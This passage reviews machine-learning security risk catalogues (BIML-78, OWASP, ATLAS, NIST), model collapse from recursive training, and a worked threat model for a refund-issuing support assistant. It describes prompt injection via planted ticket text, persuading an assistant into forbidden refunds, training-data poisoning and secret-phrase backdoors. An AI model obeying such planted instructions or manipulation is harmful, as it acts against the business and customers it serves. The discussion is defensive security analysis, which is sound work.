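The largest gap is in failures that involve no attacker. AI 100-2 notes that design and implementation flaws can cause failures such as inaccuracy, but excludes them from its scope. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticizes ATLAS for largely excluding data drift, unfairness and unintended behaviour. In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw (2023) objected to the name "adversarial machine learning" because it implies that there must be an attacker. OWASP is a partial exception, since its entries include misinformation and excessive agency, which can both cause harm by accident.

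Overfitting shows why BIML treats such flaws as security matters. A model that has memorized its training examples is easier to fool, because an attacker can get a wrong answer by changing a familiar example only slightly. Memorization also makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training set, an attack that NIST lists as membership inference. BIML's entry describes the condition that makes this attack easier, so a team can use it together with NIST's.

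Encoding integrity has some of BIML's best examples. If preprocessing converts Spanish text to a character set without accents, the model's input loses distinctions that a reader would notice. In [raw:10:metadata], the training photos of dogs are sharp stock images, while the cat photos come mostly from Facebook memes. A classifier that also receives the camera's metadata may learn to tell stock photos from memes. It could score well in testing but fail on a good photograph of a cat. None of the other three catalogues has an entry for this, although an attacker could exploit the shortcut, and that attack would count as evasion.

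Reproducibility has no real counterpart either. Feedback loops appear three times in the BIML-78, under raw data, inputs and outputs.

BIML first argued in [output:5:transparency] that opaque systems are much easier to attack because problems are harder to notice. But in [inference:3:confidence scores], it warns that a system that reveals how sure it is helps an attacker adjust the next attempt. Both can be true, and whether disclosure helps the defender investigate more than it helps the attacker will depend on who receives the information. BIML's later complaint about foundation models is more convincing because it concerns what the vendor tells its customers.

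BIML is no longer the only group to identify risks from a system's design. In the RAND report *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) analyzed generative systems part by part, from the training data to the deployment interface, and found 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them unlike ordinary software flaws.

### What the others list and BIML covers thinly

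Excessive agency is the most serious omission from the BIML-78. The generic system of 2020 ends at "outputs" and has no component for the tools a model can operate. The report's second part includes least privilege, the old principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires, but it isn't among the numbered risks. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* interprets excessive agency's rise in the 2026 OWASP ranking as a sign that losses now concentrate in autonomous systems.

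NIST has an identifier for compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) and a section on agents, while ATLAS has techniques for misusing an agent's tools. The closest BIML risk, [system:5:error propagation], covers a wrong answer that spreads through a larger decision process, but not an agent that correctly carries out a stranger's instruction using permissions it should never have had.

BIML's method could find this problem even though its list doesn't contain it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination in one system of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An analyst could spot that combination on a design diagram before anyone attacked the system, but only if the diagram showed the system's tools.

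Retrieval, the search for documents to feed to a model, is a similar case. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes attackers who poison the search results. In a system that several companies share, one customer may also be able to infer what is in another's documents, even when the login controls work. The BIML-78 has a near-match in [alg:6:confidentiality], which warns against nearest-neighbour methods for medical records because the records themselves would have to sit on the production servers. A retrieval store has the same weakness, but the entry does not cover poisoned results or keeping customers' data separate.

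The stages of an intrusion are missing because BIML set most attacks on infrastructure aside. It does describe three surfaces that an attacker could approach:

- Deployment is the easiest to reach, since an attacker can usually study the public interface at length.
- Engineering is further away but exposes the most sensitive data.
- Data sources are the furthest from the model's behaviour, yet an attacker may be able to change them without anyone noticing.

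These are places to attack, listed without an order of events. ATLAS supplies the order through tactics such as Discovery (AML.TA0008) and Impact (AML.TA0011), whose identifiers come from the independent guide *MITRE ATLAS*. A defender who catches someone trying to find out which family a model belongs to can look up likely next steps in ATLAS, but not in BIML or OWASP. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) points out that OWASP's list isn't meant to classify attackers' techniques in detail.

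### Recursive pollution

BIML's first-ranked LLM risk, recursive pollution, has no full counterpart in the other catalogues. It occurs when later models learn from earlier models' errors. OWASP's misinformation entry covers wrong answers, and its poisoning entry covers tampering with training data, but neither covers wrong answers that get into training data without tampering.

BIML's January 2024 report relied on a 2023 preprint by Ilia Shumailov's group. The final version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), appeared in Nature after BIML's report came out. The group fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that and repeated the process. Output got worse over the generations. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced errors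 that the original would hardly ever have made. The decline was much smaller when the group kept 10% of the original data in each round.

A bell curve shows why the original data matters so much. Suppose each generation draws 100 samples from the previous generation's curve and fits a new curve to them. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, a measure of the curve's spread, is 1% too low on average. The curve therefore tends to narrow over the generations, losing its tails first. After *t* generations the expected variance is 0.99^*t* of its original value, or about 37% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

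If each generation adds its 100 samples to all the earlier ones and fits a curve to the whole collection, the expected loss at the *k*th fit is only 1/(100*k*²) of the variance. The first fit loses 1%, and the total loss stays below 2% however long the process runs, even though the original samples become a tiny share of the collection. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether new output replaces old data or is added to it.

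The web is closer to the second case, since old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. A vendor can also keep its older scrapes, which matters if McGraw is right that any scrape after 2021 is "pretty suspect". But vendors filter what they collect, give some sources more weight and may draw a fixed amount of text from a web that is increasingly machine-written, which would put them somewhere between the two cases. In both theory and experiments, mixing real and synthetic text can help as well as hurt models that train on one another's data, partly because one model's output may contain material missing from another's training data.

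Keeping the old data doesn't remove false statements, either. McGraw worries about the loss of variety that the bell curve describes, and also about particular errors that people copy until they look well attested. Research on model collapse supports the first worry much better than the second.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, still considered the threat underexplored. Most earlier studies had followed a single model or used statistical stand-ins, so the team built a framework for studying a network of language models. Experiments with code-writing models have since reproduced the decline under repeated self-training. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that distortion also builds up when models pass a text through a chain of translations, though careful prompting reduced it. Their experiment did not retrain any model, so it is better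 evidence for the looped-output risks in the BIML-78 than for recursive pollution. It is also relevant to any company whose assistant writes summaries into the same document store it later searches.

As of late 2026, controlled experiments support the mechanism, but evidence from commercial models is thin. Vendors don't disclose how much machine-written text they train on. Their models have kept improving as such text spread across the web, which counts against the more alarming forecasts, including McGraw's warning to Decipher that pollution could soon get beyond anyone's control. But models could still be slowly losing rare knowledge while their average test scores rise.

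In a post collected by PulseAugur in 2026, BIML still judged pollution worse than poison, especially when the pollution is recursive. That may be right for a foundation-model maker, but ranking pollution first is hard to justify for a team building an application on someone else's model. The team can't inspect or change the training data, and it has more immediate problems, such as the agent permissions that BIML's list leaves out.

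## Using BIML's list in a security review, and who cites it

McGraw and colleagues say they wrote the 2020 list mostly to organise their own thinking, and they call it "somewhat dauntingly large". They map the risks onto nine components but leave the rest of the review to the reader, without explaining how to record the answers or how to weigh a risk in one component against a risk in another. The procedure below therefore starts with BIML's list and takes its later steps from other sources.

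### The procedure

1. Draw the system. Label each part with its BIML component and with whoever controls it. BIML's diagram has no place for document search or for tools, so add boxes for those.
2. Go through BIML's risks for each component, then the ten system-wide ones. Rewrite each as a sentence about this system, because many of the entries are too general to act on.
3. Discard the risks that don't apply and write down why. Keep the ones that only a supplier can manage, with the supplier's name next to them.
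4. Add OWASP, ATLAS or NIST identifiers where there is a counterpart, with the edition or release. Then check the diagram against OWASP's ten entries, since some of them, above all excessive agency, have no match in the BIML-78.
5. Rank the remaining risks, and give each one a control and an owner.

The last step needs a method from outside BIML. OWASP's AI Exchange, a broader guide than the top ten, has teams estimate likelihood and impact, decide how to treat each risk, assign responsibility and verify what outside parties are responsible for. Likelihood is the hard part to estimate, and O'Reilly's *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, a book chapter, recommends searching the AI Incident Database for similar systems, because an earlier failure of a similar design is one of the strongest warnings. ATLAS's maturity levels similarly help teams estimate the likelihood of attacks.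 Neither source helps much with unreported failures, so a low likelihood score may only mean that nobody has looked for the problem.

Most of the controls have to come from other sources too. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* connects ATLAS threats to the security controls in NIST's standards. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by how much risk they could remove, though RAND warns that an organisation's own threats and existing controls may change the ranking.

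### When to start from another catalogue

BIML's list is most useful during design, when the team can still easily move or drop a component. ATLAS is a better starting point for planning a test or writing detection rules because it breaks attacks into steps that testers can imitate and defenders can watch for. OWASP's list suits a quick check of an existing application.

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) rated several of these tools against his own, which gives teams that build on an LLM eight prompts, ranging from prompt injection to bias.

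| Tool | Best suited to | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIML's LLM analysis | People who train LLMs | High | High | High |
| ATLAS | LLM users | High | High | High |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs | Developers | Low | Medium | High |
| PHANTOM-B | LLM users | Low | Low | Low |

Shostack doesn't explain how he arrived at the ratings, and he has an interest in the result. Still, McGraw would probably agree about the effort, since he describes architectural risk analysis in his slides as "more intense than an attack-based approach".

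According to the summary on jmason.ie, BIML meant its analysis to help engineers secure their own LLM applications, which makes it harder to accept the claim that the analysis is for people who train LLMs. Apart from the 23 black-box risks, it lists 58 that these engineers may be able to do something about. A small team with only one afternoon would still do better to start with Shostack's eight prompts or OWASP's ten entries.

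### A worked example

Suppose an online shop is designing a customer support assistant. The assistant runs on a supplier's hosted model, searches the shop's documents and old support tickets, and can issue refunds. On the diagram, the supplier controls almost everything from the raw training data to the model. The shop controls the inputs, the document store and what happens to the outputs, and it adds boxes for the search and the refund service.

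The team quickly drops some risks, such as [raw:12:sensor], which doesn't apply because the assistant has no sensors. The team keeps the concern behind BIML's three entries on online learning, but rewrites it as two risks about the document store. Although the supplier's model doesn't change during conversations, every conversation becomes a ticket and the assistant searches old tickets, so its behaviour can still shift with use.

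Here are four of the risks that remain, in the order the team might rank them:

| Risk | BIML | Other identifiers | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the assistant into a refund that policy forbids | [input:2:controlled input stream] | LLM01:2026, LLM03:2026, AML.T0051, NISTAML.018 | Checks and limits in the refund service | Payments team |
| Instructions planted in a ticket steer a later conversation | [raw:2:trustworthiness], [raw:3:storage] | LLM01:2026, LLM09:2026, AML.T0051, NISTAML.015 | Leave tickets out of the search | Support team |
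| The assistant's own mistakes come back as search results | [raw:8:looping], [output:7:looped output] | LLM07:2026, in part | Leave tickets out of the search | Support team |
| The supplier trained the model on wrong or poisoned data | Data debt and poison in the data (BIML-LLM24) | LLM05:2026, AML.T0020, NISTAML.013, all in part | Accept, or raise with the supplier | Contract manager |

Shostack describes a case much like the refund problem. An employee files an expense claim with a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her workers' out-of-policy expenses than to argue, and Shostack expects an LLM with no other controls to approve the claim. The shop can't rely on stricter instructions to the model, so the refund service should be ordinary code that takes the customer's identity from the login, checks the order and enforces limits. If the shop caps automatic refunds at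 $2,000 a day, for instance, it can lose at most $60,000 on them in a 30-day month, however persuasive its customers are. Staff can approve larger refunds, but if they receive too many, they may start approving them unread, much as users in [system:6:cry wolf] learn to ignore alarms.

The old tickets cause two problems. A customer can write instructions in a ticket and wait for the search to return them in someone else's conversation. And if the assistant misstates the returns policy, its answer goes into a ticket, and the search may later present it as company policy. A reviewer using only ATLAS would probably find the planted instructions but miss the repeated mistake, because it involves no attack. BIML's advice on [raw:8:looping] is to look for loops in the data and avoid them. The team can leave tickets out of the search and have staff turn the useful ones into reviewed articles. That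 takes staff time, but it deals with both problems before launch.

The shop can't repair the supplier's training data, and BIML's question about how much of that data an attacker controls may not help much. Shostack cites October 2025 research by Souly and colleagues, which found that roughly 250 poisoned documents are enough to poison models across a very wide range of sizes. If so, an attacker may need only a tiny fraction of the data, and a supplier's assurance that nearly all of it is clean is weak evidence that the model hasn't been poisoned.

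The shop can still ask how the supplier chose and screened its sources, and whether it will give notice before changing the model. BIML's suggestions to regulators could also serve as questions for a supplier. The shop can raise [inference:5:user risk] too, because every customer's message goes to the supplier's servers. If the answers are poor, the shop can look for another supplier or accept the risk in writing, with a date for reconsidering it. Testing each new version of the model with questions about the shop's own policies would catch some obvious errors, but not behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers.

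### Shostack's review of the 2020 list

Shostack reviewed the BIML-78 soon after it came out in 2020, in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step but had trouble telling some entries apart. For example, he expected risks to data confidentiality to include insecure storage, but BIML lists [raw:1:data confidentiality] and [raw:3:storage] separately. The list also felt redundant to him because general problems, such as an attacker tampering with inputs, recur under several components.

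The shop would find this overlap too. [raw:2:trustworthiness], [raw:3:storage] and [data:4:storage] all depend on who can write to the document store. They are easy to merge once someone has rewritten them as sentences about the system.

Shostack also complained that the list mixes different kinds of things. He read text encoding as something an attacker could do, storage as something that could go wrong, and legal trouble as the result of something going wrong. This matters most for ranking, because a team can score a cause and its consequence as two independent risks.

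His most serious criticism was that BIML hadn't explained when or how to use the list. He asked whether senior engineers were meant to discuss the threats in a set of meetings. He concluded that the work was "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", though someone could build its core into a tool. He saw most of this as a usability problem that tests with the intended readers could measure. He guessed that specialists in machine learning security would find the list easier to use than machine learning engineers or general security staff would.

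### The IriusRisk library

IriusRisk, a company that sells threat-modelling software, released a tool of this kind in October 2023. Aouad (2023), in *Securing ML/AI Systems and Applications*, explains that the company adopted BIML's generic system and turned nine steps, from collecting raw data to generating outputs, into components that users can place on a diagram. The software lists the threats and countermeasures for each component. Aouad's example is a trading system in which a model learns from past market data and a simulator tests its suggestions before anyone trades. The diagram also includes the simulator and the outside services, so the team sees machine learning risks next to ordinary ones.

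In *IriusRisk Brings Threat Modeling to Machine Learning Systems*, Rashid (2023) quotes McGraw on how people responded when he listed risks: "Well, what am I supposed to do about that?" The library's countermeasures address that question, and McGraw said its users now know what to do. But he sits on IriusRisk's advisory board, and neither Aouad nor Rashid compares teams that used the library with teams that didn't. McGraw also suggested that companies commonly don't know where they use machine learning, and the library can't help those companies.

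### Elevation of MLsec

Shostack had also remarked that BIML's list obviously needed a card deck, since his own game, Elevation of Privilege, has 78 threat cards too. Its players use a diagram of their system to look for threats to ordinary software. Elias Brattli Sørensen of the Norwegian company Kantega adapted the game to machine learning.

*Elevation of MLsec* has four suits, for dataset, input, model and output risks, and each corresponds to one of BIML's components. Processes such as dataset assembly and evaluation have no suit, so Sørensen moved their risks to the components they connect. He distributed the system-wide risks among all four suits. A standard deck has 52 cards, which he divided into 48 risks and four wildcards for players' own ideas. According to Kantega's *How can we secure AI systems with gamification?*, the makers picked the risks by hand, taking some from BIML's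 LLM report and OWASP's top ten. With only 48 risk cards, at least 30 of the BIML-78 have no card of their own. The cards also don't include controls.

Three to six people draw a diagram of their system, deal the cards and play by rules like those of Spades. Dataset risk cards are always trumps, which fits BIML's view that data matters most. A player reads out a card and the group discusses whether the risk applies to the diagram. If it does, it can become a task in the team's issue tracker. The game's makers recommend bringing the full BIML and OWASP documents to the session because the deck includes only a selection of the risks.

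Sørensen tested the game on 39 university IT students, who played for an hour in five groups of seven or eight. Afterwards, 26 of them gave anonymous comments. Six called the game instructive, five found the game or its topic interesting, and five found it fun or engaging. But six said the rules needed a better explanation, and two wanted a clearer competitive element. The groups were larger than the game allows, which may explain some of the confusion.

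The test measured students' opinions of the game, not whether it helped them find real flaws. Sørensen acknowledges that the results may not apply to professionals. He also cites research by Tøndel and colleagues in which the original Elevation of Privilege game got teams talking about security but had an unclear effect on their projects' security.

OWASP has hosted the game since June 2025. Sydseter (2025), in *OWASP Cornucopia version 2.3 release*, announced it as an option on Copi, OWASP's site for playing security card games online. In *Does the AI do the threat modeling of your software?*, Sydseter also reports using the game on a real product, for new AI features at the company Admincontrol. However, Sydseter was promoting the game and doesn't describe the session's results.

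### Who else cites BIML

Many other references to BIML are only mentions. In a 2022 counterintelligence paper on machine learning supply chains, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) cites BIML and credits it, MITRE and Microsoft with "useful products". The footnote points to BIML's home page, not to a particular report, and the paper doesn't apply any of BIML's risks or categories.

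The legal and trade press has mostly summarised the reports. National Law Review recommended the LLM report to chief information security officers, relying partly on Dark Reading's account of it. Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* presented the first report as a move from protecting existing systems to designing secure ones. In 2020, a law firm that specialises in AI listed the same report among its references, along with NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents. The publisher O'Reilly has a short link to BIML's results page, presumably because one of its titles sends readers there.

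CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, an industry review of frameworks, has sections on NIST, MITRE, OWASP and five others, but none on BIML. Its readers mostly defend existing systems, while BIML writes for people who are still designing theirs.

RAND has made more use of BIML's work. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, recommend controls for each stage of an AI system's life. *The AI Threat Landscape*, which appears to be the guide's chapter on threats, uses BIML's 2019 taxonomy of six attack categories "as a foundation for organizing adversarial threats". RAND's *Key Sources and Recommended Reading* lists that taxonomy but neither of BIML's catalogues of risks. Anyone judging a review that claims to follow BIML should therefore check which work the reviewers used, because the six attack categories are no substitute for the 78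 risks, especially those that need no attacker.

The tables in RAND's guide have a column for the OWASP and BIML threats that each control reduces. All 25 controls in the chapter on the design phase have an OWASP tag, and ten also have a BIML tag. For models built into a company's internal products, only three of 23 controls have a BIML tag.

Some of the tags look wrong. RAND links differential privacy, which protects individual records in training data, to input extraction, but BIML would call the theft of such records data extraction. The OWASP numbers are also out of date. Sensitive information disclosure appears as LLM06, but it is LLM02 in the 2025 and 2026 editions. A team that reuses RAND's tables in its own review should first check the tags against the original catalogues.
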